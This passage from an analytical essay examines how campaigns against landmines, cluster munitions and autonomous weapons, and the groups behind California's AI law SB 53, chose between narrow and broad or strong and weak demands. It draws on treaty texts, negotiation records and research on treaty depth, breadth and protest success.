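# How advocacy movements scope demands to be winnable, and what that costs

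## What it means to scope a demand

When an advocacy campaign asks governments to control a weapon or a technology, the scope of its demand is what the rule should cover, how strict it should be, how long it should last and which exceptions the campaign will accept. A modest demand may win over more governments, but the resulting rule may leave much of the harm untouched. The movements against landmines, cluster munitions (weapons that scatter many small explosives) and autonomous weapons (which select and attack targets without human intervention) all had to weigh this trade-off, and campaigns for limits on advanced AI are weighing it now.

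The results can differ in how much they cover and how strict they are. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 covers only anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person touches them or comes close. Article 1, in the UN Mine Action Service's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, forbids governments that join "under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer such mines, or to help anyone else do so. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, is much broader and much less strict. It applies to every general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws. It forbids none of those models, but requires their developers to publish documents about risk and report serious incidents to the state.

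### Object, strength, duration and exceptions

The object of a demand is the class of weapon, system or activity that the rule applies to. The Mine Ban Treaty defines its object by design, covering mines built for a person to set off but not those built for a vehicle to set off. SB 53 uses numbers. Besides the computing threshold, it sets a revenue threshold of $500 million a year, above which developers have the heaviest duties. A drafter can also define the object by its effect. One of the older weapons rules bans any weapon whose primary effect is to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body. All three methods have problems. A design test invites argument about the designer's intent, while a number goes out of date, which is presumably why California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change SB 53's definitions.

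A demand's strength can range from disclosure through restriction to prohibition. Anti-personnel mines illustrate the last two, because governments wrote two rules for nearly the same weapons within two years. The 1996 rule, reproduced in the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005), bans mines that detectors cannot find. It lets armies continue to lay others by hand if the mines destroy or deactivate themselves, or if soldiers fence, mark and watch the area. The 1997 treaty bans all anti-personnel mines. SB 53 is harder to place on this scale. It requires a large developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes, so the law restricts conduct somewhat as well as requiring disclosure, but the developer writes the framework.

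Duration is easier to overlook in a ban than in a pause, which is temporary by definition. The Mine Ban Treaty has no end date, but any member may leave on six months' notice. A member at war when the notice runs out remains bound until the war ends.

Exceptions take several forms. The 1997 treaty excludes anti-vehicle mines fitted with anti-handling devices, which explode when someone tampers with the mine. Members may also keep a few anti-personnel mines for training deminers. Countries can't add their own exceptions when they join, because the treaty allows no reservations. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government, and the law lets developers black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish.

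A demand can be narrow in what it covers without being weak in what it requires, though people often confuse the two when discussing campaigns. The Mine Ban Treaty is narrow and strong, while SB 53 is wide and fairly weak. The 1996 mine rules covered much the same weapons as the treaty but were weaker, and a ban on every autonomous weapon would be both wide and strong. A campaign that narrows its demand gives up on some weapons altogether, whereas one that accepts a weaker rule lets even the weapons it named stay in use, under conditions.

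A demand's width also depends on which harm you have in mind. SB 53 is wide in that it covers models regardless of their purpose, but it doesn't cover any below the threshold. California's legislators wrote in the act that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and may then need further legislation.

### Choosing, conceding and reinterpreting

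The rule governments adopt seldom matches what a campaign asked for, and it matters when the difference arose. Sponsors choose a demand before talks begin. In October 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reported that they asked for 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft by the end of that year's work. They listed no specific prohibitions or restrictions, so the proposal was exact about procedure but left almost entirely open what the eventual rule would cover and how strong it would be.

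Conceding comes later, under pressure from other parties, and can happen quickly. At the conference in November 2026, a clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding agreement by 2028, but any single state could block the decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the wording through the last night. The pro-treaty states first gave up the promise of a binding text. At about two in the morning, the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and neither remained by half past three. The conference settled on a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold plainly sides with the treaty's supporters, but the drafts he describes show how little of the original proposal survived.

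That result reflects concessions diplomats made in a closed meeting, not the campaign's own choice of scope. Stop Killer Robots, the main civil society coalition on the issue, had said in October that only a time-bound mandate to negotiate binding rules would be enough. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4*, from a group that monitors disarmament talks, notes that civil society was also unable to follow the discussions on an earlier mandate in 2023.

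Reinterpretation can widen or narrow a rule after its adoption without changing the agreed words. The treaty covers mines "designed" to be set off by a person, while Canada's implementing act covers mines "designed, altered or intended" for that purpose. A mine that someone converts after it leaves the factory therefore falls under the Canadian wording without any argument about its original design. Canada's parliament was writing national law, not ruling on what the treaty means, but the definition in Canada still covers more mines than the treaty spells out.

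### Coalition size, state uptake and loopholes

The following chapters compare campaigns on three outcomes: how many organisations joined, how many governments accepted the rule, and what harm the rule still permits.

Coalition size is the easiest to count, from membership lists, joint letters or the named sponsors of a bill. It is also the easiest to read too much into, because a coalition of several hundred small groups may have no one with access to a minister. SB 53 became law with just three sponsoring organisations, which the California Legislature's bill analysis, *Artificial intelligence models*, lists as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. That is little evidence of whether a larger coalition would have won more, since sponsors are only the groups that formally put a bill forward, and others may support it.

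State uptake means acceptance by governments, which can be counted at several very unequal stages. The loosest is declared support. In November 2026 the Stop Killer Robots campaign published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) gives the same figure but describes the states as "supporting or open to negotiating" one, which is a softer claim. A month earlier Løvold had put the number of supportive countries at 130. Each figure may be right by its own criteria, but the support they count did not produce a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

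Signatures and ratifications are firmer. A government signs a treaty to show that it intends to join, and is bound once it ratifies. Riordan, a New Zealand military judge, reports in the introduction *Convention on Cluster Munitions* that 108 states had signed the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions by March 2014, but only 84 had ratified or acceded. Even the lower number can mislead, because it counts a country with no stockpile the same as one with millions of submunitions. Riordan observes that most of the early members had no cluster munitions to begin with, and that several militarily important states stayed out.

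Ratification also doesn't guarantee compliance. The Mine Ban Treaty requires each member to destroy its stockpile within four years and clear its mined areas within ten, though members can request extensions of the clearance deadline. A member can miss both deadlines and still be counted in the tally. Members can also withdraw, so the total can fall from one year to the next.

A loophole is a gap in a rule that permits the harm the rule was meant to prevent. Loopholes are hard to count because finding one means comparing the rule's text with that harm. An explicit exclusion may or may not be a loophole. For example, the cluster munitions treaty exempts weapons that carry fewer than ten submunitions, provided each submunition weighs more than four kilograms and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. Riordan argues that these weapons do not produce the wide, indiscriminate effects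 that led to the ban. If he is right, the exclusion is not a loophole. He is warier of the permission to keep some munitions for training, which he says could be used to get around the ban on stockpiling.

Other gaps are visible only on a close reading of a law's definitions. Under SB 53, the theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, is a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A theft that has not yet hurt anyone would not meet that test. Whether this is a serious loophole depends on how useful one expects early warning to be.

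The number of loopholes can also mislead, because a demanding rule tends to need more exceptions than an undemanding one. A law that requires companies to publish documents gives few people a reason to seek an exemption, and a short list of exclusions may only mean that the law has little effect on anyone. Not every continuing harm comes from a loophole, either. When a state that has not joined the cluster munitions treaty drops cluster bombs, the problem is a shortfall in uptake, which better drafting would not have fixed.

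### Consensus forums, willing states and legislatures

How much a campaign can win depends partly on who can stop it. Since 1980 governments have had a standing venue for rules on particular weapons, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention contains general provisions, while the prohibitions and restrictions are in five separate agreements called protocols. These cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after war. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and may decline the others, so members can be bound by quite different rules. In July 2023, by the count of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, 126 states belonged to the convention, but only 106 had accepted the amended protocol on mines and 97 the one on explosive remnants.

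Under Article 8 of the convention, any member may propose a new protocol. If a majority of members, and no fewer than eighteen, want to take it up, the UN calls a conference, which "may agree" on a text. The protocol takes effect six months after twenty states consent to it, and only for states that have consented. The word "consensus" doesn't appear in the article. The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) add nothing on this point and refer decisions back to Article 8. In practice, though, members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal, as Human Rights Watch complains in *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021). The veto seems to rest on custom and on a strict reading of "agree". It also extends to procedure. In *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, Varella (2024) describes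 a three-day annual meeting that had to go ahead informally because Russia would confirm the rules only with limits on observers.

Between conferences, a group of government experts does the work, and it can do only what its mandate permits. The mandate sets out what the experts must produce and by when, so much of the fighting over scope is about the mandate, long before anyone drafts a prohibition. In 2023, members told the group on autonomous weapons to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", with ten days of meetings a year. The November 2026 decision gave the group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to elaborate an instrument, and JURIST reports that states put off deciding whether it will be binding.

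A campaign that works through the CCW has to fit its demand to the least willing government, because members decide by consensus. There is still a reasonable case for working this way. The convention's preamble stresses the value of having all states join, "especially the militarily significant States", and a rule those states accept covers the armies most likely to own the weapon. Members have also reached consensus on new rules. They banned blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone had used them, and agreed the protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003.

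The alternative is a stand-alone treaty, which willing states negotiate among themselves outside the consensus forum. Some 90 countries accepted the final landmine text in September 1997, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*, and the treaty needed only 40 ratifications to take effect. Norway and a handful of partners took the same route on cluster munitions after five years in the CCW had failed to produce even a mandate to negotiate a ban. The text was adopted fifteen months after their first conference. Opponents cannot block a stand-alone treaty, but it does not bind them. Campaigners can hold out for a stronger rule and accept that some of the largest military powers will stay away, or soften the rule in the hope of bringing more of them in.

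A bill has to pass committees and floor votes in each chamber and then get the executive's signature, and its scope can widen or narrow at any stage. When SB 53 cleared California's Senate in May 2025, LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB53* listed it under a caption about a public computing cluster, foundation models and whistleblowers. According to the legislature's analysis, Assembly amendments of 5 September added the duty to publish safety frameworks, just over three weeks before the bill became law.

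In the United States, a signed state law can also be displaced by a national law on the same subject, which is called federal preemption. Governor Gavin Newsom presented SB 53 as a model for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Members of Congress have since circulated drafts that would override state laws. A House draft would suspend state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. A Senate draft would override state laws and give the federal government the power to block unsafe models, as Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported in September. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with a federal rule on incident reporting in place of its own, but only if the federal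 rule is at least substantially equivalent. Congress is not bound by that condition and can displace a state rule with a weaker one, or without replacing it at all.

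## What research says about narrow and wide demands

Political scientists have long studied the choice between a strict rule with few members and a looser one with many, mostly in treaties on trade and pollution. They call it a trade-off between depth (how much a treaty requires of its members) and breadth (how many states join). Sociologists have studied a similar choice within countries by examining which protest groups got what they wanted. Little of this work concerns weapons, so it is more useful for deciding what to look for in a disarmament campaign than for explaining how one turned out.

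### Why deep treaties are hard to keep

Depth is harder to measure than breadth, which can simply be counted, because it first has to be defined. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. By that definition, a treaty with strict terms can be shallow. The ban on cluster munitions required little change from the many early members that had none, but it would have required a great deal from a country with a large stockpile.

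Downs and colleagues argued that governments can maintain a record of compliance by signing treaties that ask for little. They were responding to scholars who had noticed that states usually comply with treaties and had concluded that enforcement hardly matters. They compared this reasoning to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes, when an orchestra that has cut its rehearsals can still play cleanly if it switches to easier music. The American-Soviet arms agreements of the 1970s are examples of treaties that asked for little. The first froze land-based missile launchers at the number already built or under construction. The second, SALT II, left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%.

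In their model of a trade treaty, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them by the same amount. Each country gains more from the treaty as the cut gets deeper, but the gain from cheating while the other complies grows faster. Each country's only deterrent is the threat to raise its own tariffs again. In their example, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to protect a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't protect a cut of more than about 37%.

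A campaign can change what it demands instead of asking for less. For more than two decades, governments limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit, or more. In 1978 governments began to require separate ballast tanks, which a port could check by asking for a certificate. Ports could detain a tanker that had none, costing its owner about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect.

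Governments can also leave out the states most likely to cheat. Downs and colleagues suggest that this may be why many deep treaties have few members, while treaties with many members tend to be shallow. But they write that they "do not know" whether states have to choose between depth and wide membership.

### When a modest treaty does more

A shallow treaty may still be better than a deep one. In *Consensus Treaties* (2002), Barrett considers goods that countries enjoy whether or not they help provide them, such as a stable climate. Economists usually model treaties to provide such goods as games in which some countries join and the rest stay out. Barrett relaxes the usual assumption about how rationally countries behave and shows that they will often do better to require every country to join, then choose the target that best serves the whole group under that condition. The resulting treaty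 is "broad but shallow" when the alternative is "narrow but deep".

Finus (2004), in *Modesty Pays*, reaches a similar result in a different way. In the standard model, members of a pollution treaty cut emissions by whatever amount is best for the members as a group. That amount grows with each new member, and so does the temptation to leave. In two versions that Finus calculates, the treaty holds together with only two or three countries. He then lets members ignore part of the damage they do to one another, so each has to cut less. As long as they still count at least three-quarters of the damage, a treaty of any given size becomes easier to hold together, because the weaker targets hurt free-riders more than they hurt members. Membership can then rise enough to reduce total pollution, although not to the level that would be best for all.

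Finus assumes that all countries are alike, so no single country drags the target far below what the others would accept. This assumption matters a good deal when applying his result to a consensus forum such as the CCW, where one reluctant government can do that.

### Different obligations for different members

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that the trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments comes mostly from a previously unexamined assumption that all members must adopt the same policy. He illustrates a model by Downs and colleagues with eleven states that vote on a single pollution limit for all members. If all eleven join, they adopt the limit that the sixth most willing state prefers. If only the five most willing join, they adopt the much stricter limit that the third prefers. Without the requirement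 of a shared limit, two countries that want a cleaner sea have no reason to pollute more when a reluctant third country joins them, because the third wants to protect only its own right to pollute.

In Gilligan's own model, the state that proposes the treaty can offer each of the others a separate limit. In his five-state example, four states would emit one unit each without a treaty and the fifth would emit two, for a total of six. A treaty among all five reduces the total to about 2.2, although the fifth state cuts its emissions by only a third. If the other four leave the fifth out, the total is about 3.5. Part of the difference comes from the fifth state's own emissions, but the other four also cut less, and their combined emissions rise from about 0.84 to 1.47.

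Gilligan admits that the fifth state would prefer to stay outside the treaty and enjoy the cleaner water without paying for it. It signs only because, in the model, one refusal stops the treaty for everybody. But most real treaties, including the Mine Ban Treaty, take effect without every relevant state.

Castro (2013) notes in *Regime design and cooperation* that many environmental agreements set separate rules for groups of countries, usually to allow for the needs of developing countries or for unequal contributions to the problem. Weapons treaties have less room for such differences. CCW members can choose among protocols, but a state can't join the Mine Ban Treaty and keep a third of its mines for use. Gilligan accepts that a single shared policy is the whole point of some agreements. A weapons ban may be one of them, if it works partly by treating the weapon as unacceptable no matter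 who has it.

### An illustration with ten states

An invented example helps show how these arguments fit together. Ten states each hold a tenth of the world's stock of some weapon. State 1 will accept a rule that covers up to 10% of its stock, state 2 up to 20%, and so on to state 10, which will accept a total ban. A campaign picks one scope, meaning the percentage of each member's stock that the rule covers, and every state that can accept it joins. The share of the world's weapons covered by the rule is the members' combined share of the stock multiplied by the scope.

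A demand of 0.5 wins states 5 to 10. Those six states hold 60% of the weapons, and the rule covers half of those, or 30% of the total. A demand of 1.0 wins only state 10 and covers 10%. Under a consensus rule, the campaign has to lower its demand to 0.1 to get state 1 to agree, and that also covers 10%. Counting members would give ten states for the 0.1 demand and one for the 1.0 demand, although both cover the same share of weapons.

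The result depends heavily on who holds the weapons. Suppose the two least willing states hold half of the stock between them, and the other eight share the rest equally. Each demand of 0.3 or more wins the same states as before, but the best result falls to about 19%. Gilligan's remedy would help in both cases. If each state accepted its own maximum, all ten would join, and the treaty would cover 55% of the weapons if they all held equal shares, or 40% if the two least willing states held half.

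So far each state has decided on its own. In practice, early joiners may make others more willing to join, for example by shrinking the market for the weapon or making its use embarrassing. Suppose that each state that joins raises every other state's limit by 0.05. With equal holdings, five states at first accept a demand of 0.6. The higher limits then bring in states 5 and 4, then state 3, then state 2, so that nine states join and the rule covers 54%. The last column of the table shows the effect on other demands.

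| Scope demanded | States that join on their own | Share covered, equal holdings | Share covered, two least willing hold half | Share covered, equal holdings, early joiners persuade others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 8 | 24% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 30% | 19% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 5 | 30% | 19% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 3 | 24% | 15% | 40% |
| 1.0 | 1 | 10% | 6% | 10% |

A total ban still wins over only state 10, because its joining raises state 9's limit from 0.9 to just 0.95. If each state that joins raises the others' limits by 0.1 instead, state 9 joins too, the two of them bring in state 8, and the chain runs all the way to state 1, so the ban covers everything. But if state 9's own limit had been slightly lower, at 0.85, the chain would have stopped at state 10 and the ban would have covered only 10%. A campaign that holds out for a total ban may be betting on a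 chain like this, and it can't know the limits in advance.

A main question about any campaign is therefore whether early joiners persuade others. In the pollution models, however, each new member often makes it more comfortable for others to stay outside. The same could happen with weapons. A state whose neighbours give up their mines might feel pressure to follow, but it might instead value its own mines more.

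A later paper, *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, presents a model in which a small coalition can grow large over time. It also adds duration to the trade-off between breadth and depth, comparing narrow, deep agreements that last with broad, shallow ones that don't. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov expect the trade-off in a group's initial trade agreement, when a large membership brings a wide mix of preferences, but not in follow-up agreements.

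### What the treaty data show

The most useful test comes from environmental treaties. In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) read 211 global treaties and protocols and recorded whether each had certain features. They then compared how many countries had ratified each by 2006, allowing for its subject and how long it had been open.

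Treaties with specific numerical targets had 30% fewer ratifications than treaties without them. Provisions for monitoring and enforcement made no detectable difference. Procedures for settling disputes were associated with 29% more ratifications, and financial or technical help for all members with 79% more. When only developing countries received the help, the estimated increase was almost 650%. The help alone may not explain that last figure because, as Bernauer and colleagues point out, treaties on problems that rich and poor countries must solve together are probably the most likely to offer such help.

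Bernauer and colleagues conclude that negotiators need not weaken a treaty to attract members, which seems a little generous to their results. A specific target comes closest to what campaigners mean by a strong rule, and it did discourage countries from joining. The finding on enforcement is also hard to interpret because, as the researchers concede, the clauses in these treaties may be too weak to deter anyone. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of world trade rules, distinguishes what members agree to do from how much their behaviour changes, and Bernauer and colleagues could code only the agreed text.

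The data count the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which had targets and enforcement, as a demanding treaty. The statistical model predicted 64 ratifications, but 109 countries had ratified. The researchers suggest that Kyoto was exceptionally popular. Another reason may be that only a listed group of countries had targets to meet, so the treaty demanded little of many states that ratified it, a difference the coding does not show. This is close to what Gilligan would predict, but it is weak evidence of whether those states would have accepted the same targets as everyone else.

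A more basic limit is that the data include only treaties that governments finished negotiating. They leave out proposals that failed during negotiations or that their sponsors had already softened. For this reason, Bernauer and colleagues think they have probably underestimated how much specific obligations deter countries. A consensus rule would also have most of its effect during negotiations, before a treaty enters the data.

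### What protest groups asked for and won

Research on protest groups has the opposite weakness. It includes the failures but gives less detail about the exact rule each group wanted. The best-known study is William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). Gamson, an American sociologist, took a random sample of 53 groups from the hundreds that challenged authority in the United States between 1800 and 1945. He coded each group on whether its opponents came to accept it as a legitimate representative, and on whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages. Fuller, in an overview of research on movements, reports that 49% of the groups succeeded on the measure of new advantages, meaning they won most or all of what they had sought.

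Groups with a single issue did better than groups with several, but the gap was far larger between groups that wanted something from their opponents and groups that wanted to displace them. Only one of the 16 groups that tried to displace an opponent won new advantages, compared with 25 of the other 37.

A group can demand a great deal from an opponent without trying to replace it, so these results don't quite amount to advice to ask for less. People who want to ban a weapon outright, for example, seldom want to abolish the army that owns it, so the result on displacement gives them little reason to settle for a restriction. The result on single issues is more relevant to scope, but groups that hope to replace the authorities probably have long lists of demands, and they may account for some of the gap between single-issue groups and the rest.

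Gamson's measure also favours groups with modest demands. If success means getting most of what you asked for, a group that wins its one small demand succeeds, while one that wins three of its ten large demands fails, even if those three did more good. *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, a textbook chapter, notes that goals are often as vague as "saving the environment" and that factions within one organisation may disagree about them, so it is not always clear what would count as success.

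Other sociologists have reanalyzed the same 53 groups several times. In *The success of protest groups*, Steedly and Foley (1979) used statistical models that consider many characteristics at once. They confirmed that groups threatening to replace or destroy established ones usually fail, and found that groups with many strong alliances did better than those that fought alone. Frey, Dietz and Kalof (1992), in *Characteristics of Successful American Protest Groups*, again found that displacement goals and internal factions were associated with failure.

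In *The Weakness of Organization*, Jack Goldstone (1980) found that a group's organisation and tactics had no real effect on whether it succeeded, and that groups tended to win during national crises. If he is right, a campaign that narrows its demand shortly before a crisis and then wins may get credit for that choice when it mostly had lucky timing.

These reanalyses agree about displacement, but they all use the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be. The groups are also all American, and none is more recent than 1945. The findings on alliances and factions are relevant to scope because a narrower demand may bring in allies but drive out members who wanted more. A more recent survey of academics, Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), lists infighting and a lack of clear political objectives as the most important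 internal threats to a movement. But a clear objective, such as "Ban all anti-personnel mines", need not be narrow.

### Radical groups and moderate demands

A campaign with a moderate demand may share its movement with groups that ask for much more. These groups can change how much support the moderate ones get, which is called the radical flank effect. They might make the moderates look reasonable, or they might discredit the whole cause.

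In *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), Herbert Haines tracked the outside income of seven American civil rights organisations from 1957 to 1970. He found that funding for the moderate ones rose as other parts of the movement became more militant. Donations are better evidence than opinions because donors give up money. But those years also brought mass marches, urban riots and major federal laws, and Haines could not observe how funding would have changed without the militants.

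*Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one on animal rights and one on climate change. The researchers kept the description of a moderate group the same and separately varied the tactics and agenda of a more radical group. Participants supported the moderates more when the radicals used tactics such as property destruction, but a radical agenda did not have that effect.

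In these experiments, the radicals helped the moderates by behaving in ways participants disliked, which made the moderates seem less radical and easier to identify with. The size of the radicals' demand did not help. This counts against the familiar argument that somebody should demand a total ban so that a restriction looks moderate beside it. However, the participants were ordinary members of the public, and a diplomat comparing two draft treaties might react differently.

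In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a British group opposed to new oil and gas projects, disrupted the M25 motorway around London for several days. Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protest for *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and the increase was linked to greater awareness of Just Stop Oil. The change was small, and because the protest was national news, there was no group unexposed to it for comparison. Just Stop Oil also combined disruptive tactics with a large demand, so the study can't separate their effects. And people may think better of a moderate organisation without becoming more supportive of its policies.

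### When a small measure weakens support for a larger one

A modest proposal can also reduce support for a more ambitious one. In *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax*, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) tested whether offering people an easy climate policy would make them less willing to accept a costly one. The easy policy was a nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves people free to decide. It enrolled households in green energy by default and let them opt out. Across six experiments, including one with people involved in policymaking, participants supported a carbon tax less when the nudge was also available.

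The researchers suggest that the nudge reduced support for the tax by giving people false hope that the problem could be solved cheaply. To test this, they told participants how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. The effect disappeared, and support for the nudge itself did not fall.

A campaign that wins a narrow rule and celebrates it as the solution could create the same kind of false hope. The experiment suggests a fairly easy precaution: stating plainly how much of the harm the rule leaves alone, which need not reduce support for the rule. The comparison with weapons is loose, though, because a nudge and a tax are different kinds of policy, while a ban on some mines and a ban on all mines differ mainly in reach. The experiments also recorded what people said they supported at one moment, whereas the early joiners in the ten-state illustration influence others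 over years. A narrow first rule could plausibly make the public feel less urgency while making governments more comfortable with the next rule.

### How issues get chosen

Much of the narrowing happens before a campaign makes any public demand. In *Activists Beyond Borders*, Keck and Sikkink (1998) argue that international activist networks organise most effectively around two types of issue. The first is bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially when a short, clear chain of causes links the harm to someone responsible. The second is the denial of equal legal opportunity.

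A farmer who loses a leg to a mine fits the first type almost perfectly. Anyone can photograph the injury, and an army laid the mine. Activists who want a cause like this have good reason to target a weapon whose victims are visible and to leave out related weapons that do harm less directly. A technology that has not hurt anyone yet fits less well. Rosert and Sauer, who compared disarmament campaigns, argue that autonomous weapons don't suit the template of earlier campaigns.

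Keck and Sikkink mainly studied issues that activists had taken up, so it is hard to tell from their cases how many equally suitable issues went nowhere. Charli Carpenter's *"Lost" Causes* (2014) also covers issues of that second kind. She held focus groups with practitioners from leading organisations and followed several issues whose promoters were struggling to get attention. She found that a few large, well-connected organisations act as gatekeepers. When one of them adopts an issue, smaller groups, donors and governments tend to take it seriously, and when they all decline, the issue usually stalls.

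The gatekeepers' decisions depend on more than the harm involved. One of Carpenter's cases is the circumcision of infant boys, which its opponents describe as bodily harm to people who cannot consent. The person responsible is easy to identify. By Keck and Sikkink's criteria the issue should be a strong candidate, but the major human rights organisations did not take it up. Carpenter attributes such decisions partly to relations between organisations, including who already works on the subject, who is proposing the new issue and how adopting it would affect existing alliances.

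People promoting an issue therefore have to satisfy a large organisation before they can satisfy a government, and they may narrow their demand to suit the organisation's mandate and reputation. Negotiation records won't show that concession, because it was made before negotiations began. They also won't show the demands that no large organisation adopted, some of which may have been wider than any that reached a conference.

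## Landmines: banning one kind of mine without exceptions, 1992–1997

Six humanitarian and human rights organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. According to Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights' *Protection from landmines and non violence*, they called in their first joint statement for an end to the use, production, trade and stockpiling of anti-personnel mines. Despite its name, the campaign did not ask governments to give up mines built to destroy vehicles. It demanded a ban on anti-personnel mines only, with no exceptions, and 122 governments signed a treaty that took the same approach in December 1997.

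### Why the campaign left out anti-vehicle mines

Histories of the campaign explain why its founders wanted a ban more fully than why they confined it to one kind of mine. One likely influence is an American law, whose origins the historian John English describes in *The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (UNODA, 2019). Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont had met a disabled boy in a Central American hospital who did not know who had laid the mine that injured him. Leahy's amendment, which became law in the month the campaign was founded, suspended American exports of anti-personnel mines. It also urged international agreements to prohibit their sale and further limit their use. English writes that this statement of purpose quickly became the campaign's goal. If so, the campaign took its focus on anti-personnel mines from a law Congress had already passed, then asked for a stronger rule.

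In April 1993 the Red Cross brought officers, manufacturers, surgeons and campaigners together in Montreux, Switzerland. ICRC (1994) reported that most participants thought a total ban on anti-personnel mines was the best solution, partly because restrictions are harder to police than prohibitions. Several called a total ban unrealistic. The military experts also said that armies without these mines would probably use adapted anti-tank mines instead.

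By 1997 there was an openly tactical reason for leaving out anti-tank mines. Wurst wrote that summer, in *Closing In On a Landmine Ban*, that many of the governments on board would drop out if the treaty banned them. Even so, Stephen Goose, who chaired the steering committee of the campaign's American branch, called them the "functional equivalent" of anti-personnel mines.

Later explanations sound more principled. Jody Williams, the campaign's first coordinator, says in Santa Clara University's *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace* that once the soldier has walked away, a mine can be set off by a grandmother collecting firewood as easily as by another soldier. *Why the Ban on Landmines?* (2022), from ICBL-CMC, the campaign's present-day organisation, argues that no technical change or rule on use could alter this. These are good reasons to prefer a ban to a restriction, but they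 don't explain why anti-tank mines were left out, since a bus can set one off as easily as a tank can.

Some of the campaign's own people later said as much. Thomas Gebauer of Medico International, one of the six founding organisations, was urging Germany to scrap its anti-vehicle mines by 2000, according to Reuters' *Humanitarian relief organisations call for a ban of anti vehicle mines*. In *Antivehicle Mines with Antipersonnel Effects*, Küchenmeister calls blaming anti-personnel mines alone a widespread misunderstanding and cites estimates that 15 to 20% of all laid mines are anti-vehicle mines. The founders may have begun with anti-personnel mines because these injured most of the people they treated. There is better evidence that they kept to them for tactical reasons, but it dates from 1997.

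### The weaker rule of 1996

As the campaign grew, the members of the CCW were revising its 1980 protocol on mines. They met in Vienna in 1995 and Geneva in 1996, and had to reach consensus. RFE/RL reported that China wanted 25 years to meet new standards on self-destruct mechanisms, and wanted its mines to stay lethal for up to five years. Russia, India and Pakistan joined China in resisting most of the proposed restrictions.

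The amended protocol, adopted on 3 May 1996, still let armies lay detectable anti-personnel mines under certain conditions. It restricted transfers of mines and extended the rules to civil wars, but governments could put off some requirements for up to nine years.

The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* put much of the rule in a binding technical annex. A mine had to give a detector at least as strong a signal as eight grams of iron. No more than 10% of the mines scattered by aircraft or artillery could fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. They also needed a backup that deactivated the rest, so that no more than one in a thousand still worked after 120 days. The experts at Montreux had put the failure rate of existing self-destruct mechanisms at about 10% and said it would have to fall considerably. The 10% limit therefore required little more than manufacturers already achieved,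 though the backup requirement was stricter.

The American delegate, Matheson, defended the outcome. According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 14th Meeting* (1996), he said the protocol would substantially reduce civilian casualties if states widely observed it, and called it a first step towards eliminating the mines. He did think a nine-year deferral excessive. (Sixteen months later, in Oslo, his own government asked for one.)

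The Red Cross delegate called the limits on use "woefully inadequate". He worried mainly that they would encourage armies to buy a new generation of mines while prohibiting hardly any existing type. A speaker for the campaign told the same meeting that governments had worked long and hard to "make room in the law" for the weapon. The campaign opposed the compromise because a technical standard, unlike a ban, would establish which mines were acceptable.

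More than 40 governments already said they favoured a total ban, but by Wurst's account only four had backed language calling for one at the conference. Most supporters had apparently limited their proposals to what the conference could agree on.

#### "Primarily designed"

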